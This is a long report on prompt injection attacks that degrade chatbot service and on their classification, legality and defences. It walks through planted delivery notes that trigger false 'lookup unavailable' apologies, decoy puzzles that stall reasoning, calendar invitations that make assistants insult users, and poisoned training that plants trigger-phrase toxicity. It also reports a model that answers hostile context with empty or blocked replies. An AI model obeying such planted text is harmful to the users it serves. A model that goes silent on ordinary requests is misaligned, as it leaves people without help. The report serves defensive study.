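It isn't obvious whom this attack would hurt, since the attacker is the one asking the question. Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to earlier work in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* and tried to reach other users. They attacked chatbots that keep learning from their conversations, as Tay did. A program posing as an ordinary user made toxic remarks to the chatbot, which then learned from them.

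When 30 per cent of the training conversations contained such remarks, a chatbot based on the model BART gave toxic replies to 22 per cent of harmless messages. BlenderBot, which had some safety training, did so for 8 per cent. When the share was 1 per cent, both rates were 0.2 per cent or lower, so an attacker would have to supply a large part of the conversations.

The researchers also trained the chatbots to give toxic replies only when a message contained a particular phrase. An attacker could use this to single out people who mention their religion, for example. With a tenth of the conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 75 per cent of messages with the phrase. BlenderBot's rate never exceeded 7 per cent.

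Both studies used software to judge which replies were toxic, and neither involved users. The chatbots were also far smaller than current ones, which have far more safety training. Even so, the calendar attack was easier to carry out than either older method because it required neither a search for a weakness nor influence over the model's training. Current models also follow detailed instructions, so an attacker can choose the exact message, such as a false diagnosis, and aim it at one person.

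### Who is most exposed

A chatbot failure is a bigger problem for a person in crisis, who may have turned to the chatbot because nobody else was available, than for someone who can easily get help elsewhere. In *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review for physicians, Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025) warn that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot cannot look after them in a crisis.

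The review also suggests that failures can feel like rejection when a product seems human. This is based on research into faults such as password errors, so it applies only loosely to a chatbot that refuses to talk. The review also reports that people lost less trust in a humanlike chatbot than in a machinelike one when it misunderstood them, but that angry customers judged a company more harshly if its chatbot seemed human.

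Many of the participants in the South African study had little support from other people. Of the 44, 13 rarely or never had someone to confide in, and 21 rarely or never had someone with whom they could share their most private worries. One man thought that such an app could respond immediately if someone said he was thinking of killing himself. If an attack stalled the chatbot at that point, that person might not get help in time, and a message like the one in the calendar test could be dangerous.

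Almost all the interviewed participants also worried about the cost of mobile data. Text uses little data, but having to repeat a question because the chatbot has stalled gives someone with a small balance another reason to give up.

An attack can also harm patients without distressing them at first. If a reassuring summary of a hospital letter leaves out the cancer, the patient who reads it will probably feel relieved. A survey of patients' feelings straight after the conversation would record this as a good result.

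### The missing experiment

The attack studies described here measured tokens, seconds and success rates, but not how users felt. In the user studies, researchers asked about frustration and anxiety, but the causes were accidental failures or delays the researchers had introduced, not attacks. These studies therefore provide no direct figure for how much distress a given attack causes.

A user who doesn't know about an attack sees the same refusal or delay that an ordinary fault would cause, so she should react similarly at first. Attacks that make a chatbot refuse without explanation could therefore make some anxious people more anxious, as accidental refusals have done.

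Short delays probably do little harm. When Miao and colleagues made a tenth of the requests to their server hostile, a typical answer took about a second longer. Tan and colleagues found no significant rise in frustration from a much larger difference in waiting time. But a Sudoku decoy takes roughly 21,000 reasoning tokens, which at the normal speed of Miao and colleagues' server would keep the user waiting almost four and a half minutes for the first word. This is 13 times the longest wait that Tan and colleagues tested, so their results can't be used to predict how people would react, though many would presumably leave.

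Accidental failures are a poorer guide to what happens when an attacker chooses the victim or repeats the attack. They also can't show how people feel when they learn that someone caused the failure on purpose. A person might forgive a broken chatbot but be frightened to learn that a former partner wrote its insults.

Researchers could safely test some of these effects by giving people a real errand, such as moving an appointment, and inserting a command that makes the chatbot claim to be under maintenance. They could measure the time lost and the frustration, and afterwards tell half of the participants that an attacker was responsible. Exposing people in crisis to abusive messages would be much harder to justify, so evidence about them will probably have to come from real incidents. Investigators can recognise these incidents as attacks only if the operator has kept a record of what the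 chatbot read before it replied.

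## Is this a security problem, a safety problem or bad service?

OpenAI classed Johann Rehberger's report of false memories in ChatGPT as a model safety issue, not a security issue. That label can determine who handles a report like his. Security teams defend a system against people who mean harm. Safety work covers harm from the system, whatever the cause, and customer-service staff deal with answers that are merely slow or useless.

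*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar line between intentional harm, which includes attacks on AI systems, and unintentional harm, which includes AI failures and failures of human oversight. Inserting a command clearly counts as intentional harm. But a customer who reads the parcel chatbot's false apology can't tell whether an attack or a failure caused it, and at first the company can't either.

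### From the chatbot's parts to the attacker's goals

Early researchers sorted attacks by the part of the chatbot they affect. In *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants*, Ye and Li (2020) divided a chatbot into four modules. The client module takes the user's typed or spoken input, the communication module carries the messages, the response generation module interprets them and composes a reply, and the database module stores data such as past messages and preferences.

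They already knew that long answers could deny people service. In one of their examples, an attacker uses many computers to ask a chatbot for a story and tricks the server into sending all the replies to one user, overloading that user's connection. They list this attack under the communication module because the long answers do their damage as network traffic. In the newer over-generation attacks, the bottleneck is usually the hardware that generates the answer.

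One defence compares the internet addresses sending current traffic with those seen in the past. This would miss the parcel note, because all the requests come from the company's usual customers.

Ye and Li also listed inputs that make a chatbot give false information or use offensive language, but under the response generation module. The parcel note shows the weakness of sorting by module, because it could fit under two. It is stored in the database but has no effect until the language model reads it.

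Qammar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space*, kept the four modules and added each attack's impact, its route into the system and possible countermeasures. For inputs that draw abusive replies, they listed the impact as wrong information and abusive content, which describes the reply rather than its effect on the reader. Their table mentions psychological issues once, as an effect of wiretapping. They also extended the subject to ChatGPT, but mainly by showing how criminals could use it to write malware and phishing emails. The victims in those examples are not the chatbot's users.

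In the NIST classification of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues sorted attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants. They name four goals:

- **Availability breakdown:** disrupting other users' timely and consistent access to the system's outputs or functions.
- **Integrity violation:** making the system work against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker.
- **Privacy compromise:** getting restricted information, such as training data or a user's documents.
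- **Misuse enablement:** getting round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

The first definition refers to other users, so a customer who makes the chatbot useless in her own chat has not attacked its availability.

Vassilev and colleagues list three indirect injection techniques against availability: time-consuming background tasks, bans on using a tool such as web search, and disruptive output formatting. All three come from the Bing Chat tests by Greshake and colleagues.

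Disruptive formatting shows how losses of availability and integrity can overlap. Putting lookalike letters into the search terms disables the search, which is a loss of availability. If the chatbot then invents an answer, that is normally an integrity violation. NIST also counts a "failure to generate helpful outputs" as a loss of availability, so a fluent but empty reply could be classified as either.

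Attacks that slow a chatbot's answers fit NIST's categories less well than one would expect. NIST has a category for attacks on energy use and response time, but its index lists it only under predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts instead of writing text. For generative AI, the index puts direct prompt injection under availability, but the chapter on direct attacks mentions only misuse, privacy and integrity as example goals. In June 2025 NIST announced an error on the page with this part of the index, so the mismatch may be a mistake. A subscriber who enters puzzles to tie up a provider's servers is attacking availability by NIST's definition, but the three listed techniques all assume that a third party planted the text.

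Vassilev and colleagues exclude faults that arise without an attacker. If a stranger's note causes the parcel chatbot to say that the lookup is unavailable, that message belongs in their classification, but the same message caused by a programming mistake does not.

### What OWASP and MITRE count

OWASP's ranking of risks mixes methods, weaknesses and consequences. Prompt injection, ranked first, is a method. Respan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, summarises the current entry as covering any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input need not come from a user or be readable by a person. Every inserted command that works fits this definition, whatever it does to the user.

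Unbounded consumption, in sixth place, is a weakness in which the application doesn't properly limit how much work people can make the model do. In 2023 OWASP called a narrower version of this risk "model denial of service". *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* widened it to include degraded service and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the operator's bill. The wider version also includes copying a model by sending it many queries, which need not affect other users.

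In every example scenario in the 2025 entry, the attacker sends the requests himself. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the changes by the security company Invicti, the 2026 edition puts more weight on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger very expensive computing at almost no cost to himself, including through reasoning models and chains of tools. This fits a decoy problem in a retrieved page much better than the 2025 scenarios do, but it doesn't fit the parcel note. The customer there gets nothing, yet a short apology takes no more computing than a real answer.

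Misinformation, in seventh place, is output that is wrong, incomplete or misleading but credible enough to influence a decision. It needs no attacker, so OWASP includes the accidental faults that NIST leaves out. Security specialists voted it near the bottom of the ranking, but it ranked near the top in OWASP's collection of 7,714 incidents, the widest such gap for any entry. Respan reports that the incidents came from vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The AI harms database probably contains many accidents, which may explain part of the gap.

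MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its *Denial of AI Service* entry covers floods of requests, as well as inputs that require a lot of useless computing. Its *Cost Harvesting* entry covers attempts to raise the victim's costs, including adversarial prompts that enter the model's context and make it consume resources. A decoy problem could go under either entry, depending on whether the attacker wanted to slow the service or increase the bill, and someone who finds the decoy on a web page may be unable to tell which. The effects also overlap, since the entry for *Excessive Queries*, a subtype of cost harvesting, mentions delays and lost service for legitimate users.

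ATLAS also has entries for the harm that follows. MITRE's *External Harms* divides it into harm to the organisation, its users and the general public. *User Harm* covers harm to individual victims and gives financial and reputational harm as examples. Its definition does not mention customers' lost time. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* does mention wasted time, but it is the time that the victim organisation's staff spend reviewing false alarms.

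### A refusal, a slow answer, a useless answer and an insult

The table applies these definitions to four attacks. The classifications are this report's interpretation, not the three organisations' own. The MITRE column covers only each attack's effects.

| Attack | NIST goal | OWASP 2026 risk | MITRE ATLAS effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: a delivery note makes the chatbot say its lookup is unavailable | Availability and integrity | Prompt injection | User harm |
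| Slow answer: a retrieved page contains a decoy problem | Availability | Prompt injection, unbounded consumption | Denial of AI service, cost harvesting |
| Useless answer: a hidden style guide removes a cancer from a summary | Integrity, perhaps availability | Prompt injection, misinformation | User harm |
| Insult: a calendar invitation makes an assistant abuse its user | Integrity, perhaps misuse | Prompt injection | User harm, reputational harm |

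The slow answer is the easiest to classify because its effects are delay and expense, which security specialists have long measured. The refusal is harder to classify because the customer loses access to her delivery status, which is an availability problem, but the attacker causes this by making the chatbot give a false reply, which is an integrity problem. An operator who thinks only of availability might check only that the servers are up. An integrity check that compares what the lookup returned with what the chatbot told the customer would expose the attack.

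The insult's classification varies most. It is an integrity violation because the assistant insults the user instead of reading out the calendar. It might also count as misuse enablement if the command gets past rules against abusive language. The threat model for OpenClaw, an agent program, lists offensive replies caused by prompt injection under "reputation damage" and matches them to the ATLAS entry Erode AI Model Integrity. This treats whoever the agent speaks for as the main victim. MITRE's *Reputational Harm* likewise concerns public trust in organisations. The effect on the person who hears the insult fits best under user harm, whose definition is broad enough to include distress but doesn't mention it.

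MITRE's *Societal Harm* includes offensive language as a harm to people, and its example is the exposure of children to vulgar content. That example concerns protecting a group from unsuitable material, so it poorly describes a message that someone wrote to frighten one particular adult.

### Should distress count as a security harm?

Suppose a man sends his former partner an invitation like the one in the test by Nassi and colleagues because he wants to frighten her. He doesn't want her data or care whether her assistant keeps working. NIST sorts attacks by goal but has no category for frightening the user, so his message gets the same label as a product review that steers shoppers to a rival's water bottles. A good reason to count distress is that it can be the whole purpose of an attack, and the user is the person it harms.

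In practice, security teams usually fix the most severe problems first, so a harm that adds nothing to the severity score is likely to wait. Nassi and colleagues included effects on mental health when they rated their attacks, so distress can be rated on a security scale, though they had to estimate the rating themselves.

An engineer can measure how long a reply took or check whether data left the system, but distress is harder to score because the same reply can affect two people very differently. A severity score based on the average user would miss people who become more anxious when the chatbot refuses a request, while one based on the most vulnerable user would rate almost every fault as severe.

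Sceptics can also point out that an attack often looks just like a fault. Many of the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues tried were broken, apparently without any attack. A security team that investigated every frustrated customer's case would spend nearly all its time on expired allowances and bad software.

This last objection is about detection. A crashed server also looks much the same whether an attacker or a bug caused it, yet security teams still treat deliberate crashes as their responsibility. The measurement problem is more serious, but it isn't unique to distress. MITRE lists reputational harm, which is also hard to measure.

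One workable rule would be to classify an incident as a security matter based on its cause, and to rate its severity partly by the distress it causes. If investigators find an inserted command, the security team should handle the case even if no data leaked and no server slowed down. A false diagnosis read aloud would rank above a joke recipe for flan, although both are integrity violations. Accidental failures would stay with the safety or service teams. An operator whose users may be in crisis needs to plan for both attacks and accidents, because a chatbot that stops answering when a user urgently needs help is a safety problem regardless of the cause.

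### Computer-crime law

In criminal law, a prosecutor generally has to show that someone impaired a computer system without permission, and that they meant to or at least knew the risk. Both points are separate from how the users felt.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly cause "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information.

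These words seem to fit the parcel note very well, but Congress chose them decades before a plain English sentence could work as a command to a computer. That alone may not matter much, because the note is at least "information". Damage is harder to prove, because the database still holds the correct status and the servers run normally. A prosecutor would probably argue that the chatbot is itself a program, that the note impaired its integrity, and that customers could no longer get the information they came for.

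A federal appeals court held in *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011) that a transmission causes damage if it diminishes the victim's ability to use its data or systems. The case was a civil suit over a union campaign that swamped a house builder with phone calls and emails. The court's broad definition of damage helps the prosecutor, but the builder's problem was the volume of messages, and the parcel company receives only one note.

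The defence could argue that the company authorised this note by inviting senders to write notes. It could also dispute intent, since the Act requires the sender to have meant to cause damage. Someone who hides a recipe on his own website as a joke probably didn't mean to. Even a trap for AI systems raises a doubt, because its author only publishes a page, which somebody else's program then fetches.

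The maximum sentence for a first offence rises from one year to ten if the attack has certain results. These include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, interference with a person's medical care, and a threat to public health or safety, but not distress. The cost of an interrupted service counts towards the $5,000, so the parcel company might include what it paid extra staff to answer its phones. A command that removes a diagnosis from a hospital summary might count as interference with medical care.

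Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 looks like a closer fit. It covers anyone who does something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and who intends to impair the operation of a computer or program, hinder access to a program or data, or make data less reliable. Being reckless about these effects is enough, and the effects can be temporary. The parcel note hinders customers' access to their delivery data, so a British prosecutor wouldn't have to show that it damaged anything.

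An English court might reject the argument that the company invited the note. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company that accepts email does not consent to messages sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a parcel company that accepts notes for its drivers has not consented to one that sabotages its chatbot. However, the court was applying an earlier version of section 3, and the harm again came from the volume of emails.

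No court appears to have decided whether either law covers a sentence in ordinary language that makes a chatbot refuse, stall or insult people. Lawyers told Gizmodo that getting free programming from a shop's chatbot was unlikely to be criminal hacking, but they were discussing people who wanted the chatbot to work, so their view has little bearing on sabotage.

A prosecutor may do better with communications laws when an attack causes distress. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message containing information the sender knows to be false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to someone likely to encounter it, without a reasonable excuse. An invitation with an invented diagnosis could qualify, although a court would have to decide whether it matters that an assistant delivered the message. A bare insult would fall outside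 the offence because it contains no knowingly false information.

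## Which defences stop a chatbot from obeying inserted commands?

The parcel company's customers would give up on its chatbot long before anyone was convicted, so the company would rather stop the chatbot from obeying the note. It can mark outside text as data, rent a model trained to rank instructions by their source, add a filter, or design the system so that outside text cannot choose the chatbot's actions. Much of the research on these defences concerns stolen data and unauthorised actions, such as a payment to a stranger. A defence that prevents both may still do little to ensure that a customer can find out where her parcel is.

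### Marking outside text as data

The easiest defence to add changes only the text that the model reads. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes a family of such changes, called *spotlighting*. In delimiting, the software puts a special marker before and after each piece of outside text, and the system prompt explains what the markers mean. In datamarking, the software replaces every space in the outside text with a special character, so that the marking runs through the whole passage. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to take instructions from text marked this way.

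In prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the user's task after every tool result, so that the task is the last thing the model reads before it continues. *RAISED* (2026) notes that delimiting and sandwiching need no extra training or second model, but that sandwiching makes the context longer. If a customer's question is 30 tokens long and the chatbot makes 20 tool calls, the repeats add 600 tokens.

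Datamarking can cost more. Many English words are a single token with the space included, so putting a marker between each word and the next can roughly double the number of tokens in the outside text. This hardly matters for a two-line delivery note, but it matters more for a chatbot that reads long documents, because the operator pays for the extra tokens and the context window has a fixed size.

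David C accepts that marking outside text makes injection harder, and that even wrapping it in XML tags, which label where a passage begins and ends, can help. Labelling a scraped page as tool output also helped in a test shop built by Kaya and colleagues. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that a text's style influences a model more than its label does, so an operator should expect marking only to make injection less likely to succeed.

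Marking can protect the service as well as the data, because a model that ignores the command gives the right answer. How well this works probably depends on the command. Sandwiching, for example, repeats the customer's question straight after a delivery note. If the note tells the chatbot to recite a flan recipe, the recipe clearly doesn't answer that question. If the note tells it to apologise that the lookup is unavailable, the apology is a plausible reply, so the repeated question gives the model less reason to ignore the command.

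### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to a computer's operating system, which reserves some actions for its core, the kernel. A model that doesn't rank its instructions treats every one as if it came from the kernel. The paper proposes training the model to follow the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict.

For this, the model needs a signal of each token's rank. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) gives the highest rank to instructions from the system and the user, the next to outside data, and the lowest to the model's own responses. It compares three kinds of signal:

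- Special tokens, whose meaning the model learns in training, mark where instructions and data begin.
- A learned list of numbers, added to the embedding of every token, carries the rank of that token into the model.
- AIR, the paper's own proposal, adds the signal to the model's intermediate representations, which are the numbers it computes between reading a token and predicting the next one.

The researchers combined these signals with training on attacks. They trained one version of the model on examples of correct answers and another on pairs of answers in which one was preferred.

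Greshake and colleagues suspected that a chatbot's earlier answers kept an inserted command working. Giving the model's own responses the lowest rank might help in such cases. The chatbot should then recover more easily when the customer asks again, and it might be harder to fool with a forged reply in the chat history. Both are guesses from the design and need testing.

Training models on attacks makes them more resistant, and Google credits it with a significant improvement in Gemini 2.5. According to SecurityWeek, one type of attack that adapts to its target succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email test, and 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old. Published defences of every kind have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

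A ranking does little for the parcel company here because it only settles conflicts between instructions. The company's system prompt tells the chatbot to be polite and to use the lookup for questions about deliveries. The stranger's note breaks neither rule, since the chatbot does use the lookup and the apology is polite. The model has to infer that the company would not want a sender's note to decide what it tells customers.

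The company could contradict the inserted text by adding a line to the system prompt saying that delivery notes never determine whether the lookup works. Explicit prohibitions made it harder for Kaya and colleagues to divert their test chatbot, though their attacks used forged messages. To write such a line, the company would have to anticipate the stranger's lie.

### Resistance figures for recent models

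An operator who rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it, so in practice the operator mainly chooses which one to rent. Developers now publish the share of test attacks that succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results from August 2026, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives those from October. For Anthropic's models, the technology news site The Decoder reports results from a test by the security company Gray Swan that allows the attacker up to 15 attempts.

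| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct injection | about 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
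| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The OpenAI and Gray Swan figures come from different tests, so they can't show which company's models are safer. OpenAI may also have changed its tests between August and October, which makes the fall from 3.77 to 2.87 per cent only a rough sign of progress. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, cover newer models.

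Direct injection has almost stopped working in OpenAI's tests, but indirect injection still works about once in 35 attempts. Indirect injection matters more for attacks meant to degrade service, because a customer who injects a command directly usually spoils only their own chat.

Attack success rates can differ widely between settings, so a single percentage can be misleading. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded in 17.8 per cent of cases. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

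If each attempt had the same independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79 per cent (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79). The attackers needed about 200, so the chance must have varied between scenarios, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and almost always failing in others.

This unevenness affects how to interpret a figure like 2.87 per cent. Suppose 1,000 customers' questions retrieve the stranger's note. If each conversation separately had a 2.87 per cent chance of going wrong, about 29 customers would get a bad answer and the rest would notice nothing. A delivery service could tolerate that, though a bank could not, because a single success can empty an account. But all 1,000 conversations contain the same note, so the average could instead mean that most notes never work and a few work on nearly everyone. The stranger would then only have to keep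 rewriting his note until he found one that worked.

The best result so far is for Opus 5 in a web browser, where Anthropic recorded no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of the attacks people might try, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit (roughly 3 divided by 129). The rate could be higher in practice because attackers can choose attacks unlike those tested.

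A public competition in November 2026 suggests that ordinary people are not very good at breaking chatbots. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 per cent broke a model, and only 1,179 participants succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so the choice of model made a nearly fortyfold difference. However, Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, and the participants were trying to win prizes, unlike someone pranking a parcel company's chatbot.

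### What counts as a successful attack

These tests count an attack as successful when the model does what the tester wanted, and testers mostly try to cause dramatic harm. PromptArmor, a security company, describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark looks for data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. A command that made Gemini apologise and do nothing would cause none of these. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in the company's own test environments, not the chance of a breach in a working product.

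The security company Reco ran a test that included operational disruption, a category covering attacks that waste resources or degrade a service. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got almost the same overall safety score, but for different reasons. Opus 4.8 usually told the user that it had found a suspicious instruction, explained why, and declined to follow it. Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 4.8.

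An empty reply works well as a defence against theft, but when the attacker wants to disrupt service, it can be about as bad for the user as the attack. If the parcel chatbot recognised the stranger's note as hostile and went silent, the customer waiting for her medicine would get no help and the stranger would have got what he wanted, yet the test would record a successful defence. In Reco's operational disruption category, Fable 5 blocked its reply completely, with no explanation, 37 per cent of the time. Reco's rates come from conversations that contained attacks, so they don't measure how often Fable 5 blocks replies to ordinary users.

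A better score for this purpose would count how often the user gets a correct answer while the hostile text is in the context window. A model could fail by obeying the command or by refusing to answer the user because the command is there.

### Filters and the honest messages they block

Filters around the model may cause some of Fable 5's failures to respond. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. These safeguards detect dangerous requests rather than inserted commands, but either kind of filter can block a harmless message by mistake.

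When hostile messages are rare, a filter with even a small false positive rate turns away many honest users. Suppose the parcel chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are hostile. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest messages blocks 999 of them. Even if it also catches every attack, only about 9 per cent of the messages it blocks are hostile.

More generally, if p is the share of messages that are hostile and f is the share of honest messages that the filter wrongly blocks, the number of honest messages blocked for each hostile one is

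f × (1 − p) / p.

To reduce the number of honest customers turned away to one per attacker, the parcel company would need a filter that wrongly blocks only about 0.1 per cent of honest messages. If attacks are as rare as the public record suggests, the filter would have to be better still. With 1 hostile message in 100,000, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest messages would turn away about a thousand honest customers for each attacker.

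A bank might accept a filter that wrongly blocks ten customers for every theft it prevents. That trade looks much worse when the attack only makes a conversation useless, because the filter then makes ten conversations useless to protect one. In a direct injection, where the attacker types the command into the chat, the protected conversation is the attacker's own.

Filtering what the chatbot retrieves makes more sense. One delivery note may reach 500 customers, so blocking it once can protect 500 conversations. The software can also leave out a suspicious note and let the chatbot answer from the rest of the lookup result. If the note was harmless, the customer loses a detail about the delay but still learns that her parcel is on the van. Someone who sets off the filter on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues did, can also do less damage, because the filter removes only the attacker's own text.

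*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) mentions sanitising tools that rewrite, mask or remove instructions in incoming text. These tools are hard to apply to delivery notes because nearly all the honest ones are instructions too. For example, a sender may tell the driver to leave the parcel with a neighbour. A tool that removed anything resembling a command would also remove that note, and the customer would not know where the parcel was. The tool has to distinguish commands meant for the chatbot from those meant for other people, which is harder than detecting commands.

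The simplest filters check for known bad phrases. David C warns against relying on them, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. The parcel note would get past such a filter without rewording, since it reads like an ordinary service announcement.

Google uses filters as one of several layers of defence. Its protection for Gemini combines a model trained on attacks, separate models that detect malicious instructions, and safeguards in the surrounding system. Google says it aims to push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or take more resources. This may work particularly well against people who only want to spoil a service, because they have no money to gain, whereas a thief may spend weeks on an attack that pays.

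### Designs that isolate untrusted text

A designer can assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile text, and can limit the consequences instead of trying to recognise the text. In the Dual LLM pattern, the model that plans the work and can use tools never reads outside text. A second model, which has no tools, reads it instead. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, implements this pattern.

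At the parcel company, it could work like this:

1. The planning model reads the customer's question and writes a short program: look up this tracking number, extract the delivery status from the result, and show it to the customer.
2. The software runs the lookup, which returns the status and the depot's notes. It labels this material with its origin.
3. The reading model extracts the status. Its output keeps a label showing that it came partly from strangers.
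4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. It might refuse, for example, to send a customer's address anywhere that a note had suggested.

The stranger's note never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step to the program, even if the reading model treats the whole note as true. The company doesn't have to retrain either model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this defence with a sandbox, which restricts the channels a program may use. If a sandbox allows email, an inserted command can still send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each message and where its contents came from.

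*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools, CaMeL was considerably more secure than spotlighting, sandwiching or restricting the available tools. It also completed slightly less of its assigned work. Such a loss can occur because a planner that can't read the documents can't change its plan when one contains something unexpected.

CaMeL also depends on the soundness of the software that runs the plan. Plans are written in a restricted version of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that can repeat only a limited number of times.

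Even with CaMeL, the parcel customer may still get the false apology. The reading model has to read the note to find the status. If it obeys the note, it reports that the lookup is unavailable, and the program shows this to the customer as planned. CaMeL controls which actions the chatbot takes and where data goes, but this attack changes only what a permitted reply says, so it breaks no rule. The chatbot still calls only the tool it was supposed to call, sends no data to a stranger and answers the person who asked.

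The same gap lets through some attacks that waste computing power. A decoy problem in the note could still make the reading model reason for minutes before returning the status. CaMeL should do better against the long tool chains that Zhou and colleagues built, because a tool's replies could not add steps to a finished plan. Limited loops would also help. But the planning model still has to read a tool's description to know how to use it, so a company that takes a tool from an untrustworthy supplier exposes the planning model to some outside text.

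The parcel company could remove most of the remaining risk by giving the reading model less to do. The lookup already returns the status in its own field, so ordinary software can copy it to the customer's screen without passing it through a model. The reading model would then only pick a reason for the delay from a fixed list, such as traffic, weather or a wrong address. At worst, a hostile note could make it pick the wrong reason. However, the chatbot could no longer explain anything that isn't on the list, and an operator who applies this to every kind of question ends up with the menu-driven chatbot that the language model was meant to replace.

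David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that has read a stranger's note should therefore not be able to issue refunds, because the stranger can't. The rule is simple and works well for actions. Taken literally, though, it would also stop the chatbot from speaking to customers in the company's name once it had read a note, since the stranger has no right to do that either. Few operators would go that far, so the chatbot's replies remain vulnerable to inserted commands.

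### Whether a complete fix is possible

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in its December 2025 guidance that there may never be a defence that completely stops a chatbot from obeying inserted commands. David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C thinks filters, marking and training can only reduce the risk in a language model. He puts more trust in fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do, and he advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

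The developers largely agree. Google says indirect injection is not a problem that one solves and moves on from, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The near-zero attack success rates of 2026 came after these statements and weaken the more pessimistic reading of them, because a model that resists nearly every attack may be good enough for many purposes even if the underlying flaw remains. But the low rates come mostly from tests of forbidden actions, and the National Cyber Security Centre's preferred remedy also works best against such actions.

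David C also says that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be the wrong use for a language model. A parcel company can probably tolerate it, because a customer who gets a false apology can still telephone. A service for people in crisis would find the same risk much harder to justify, because some of them have nobody else to turn to at night.

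## What keeps the service usable when a command gets through?

A customer who gets a false apology can phone the parcel company only if she can find the number and somebody answers. An operator that accepts some risk from inserted commands therefore has to limit how much computing one reply can use and give people another way to get answers when a command spoils a conversation. Most of these measures also help with ordinary faults.

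### Caps on length and time

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of tokens in a reply. When the model reaches the cap, the software stops it. A time limit stops the model after a set number of seconds.

In the earlier queue example, a tenth of the requests took 60 seconds instead of 2, and the average wait rose to about 83 seconds. If the server stops any request that reaches 10 seconds, the average service time falls from 7.8 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 seconds, so the server is busy 28 per cent of the time. The average of the squared service times falls to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6, and the average wait becomes 0.1 × 13.6 / (2 × 0.72), or about 1 second.

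The same formula gives the wait for other limits.

| Time limit | Share of time the server is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 83 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 48% | 9 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 38% | 3.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 28% | 0.9 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 23% | 0.4 seconds |

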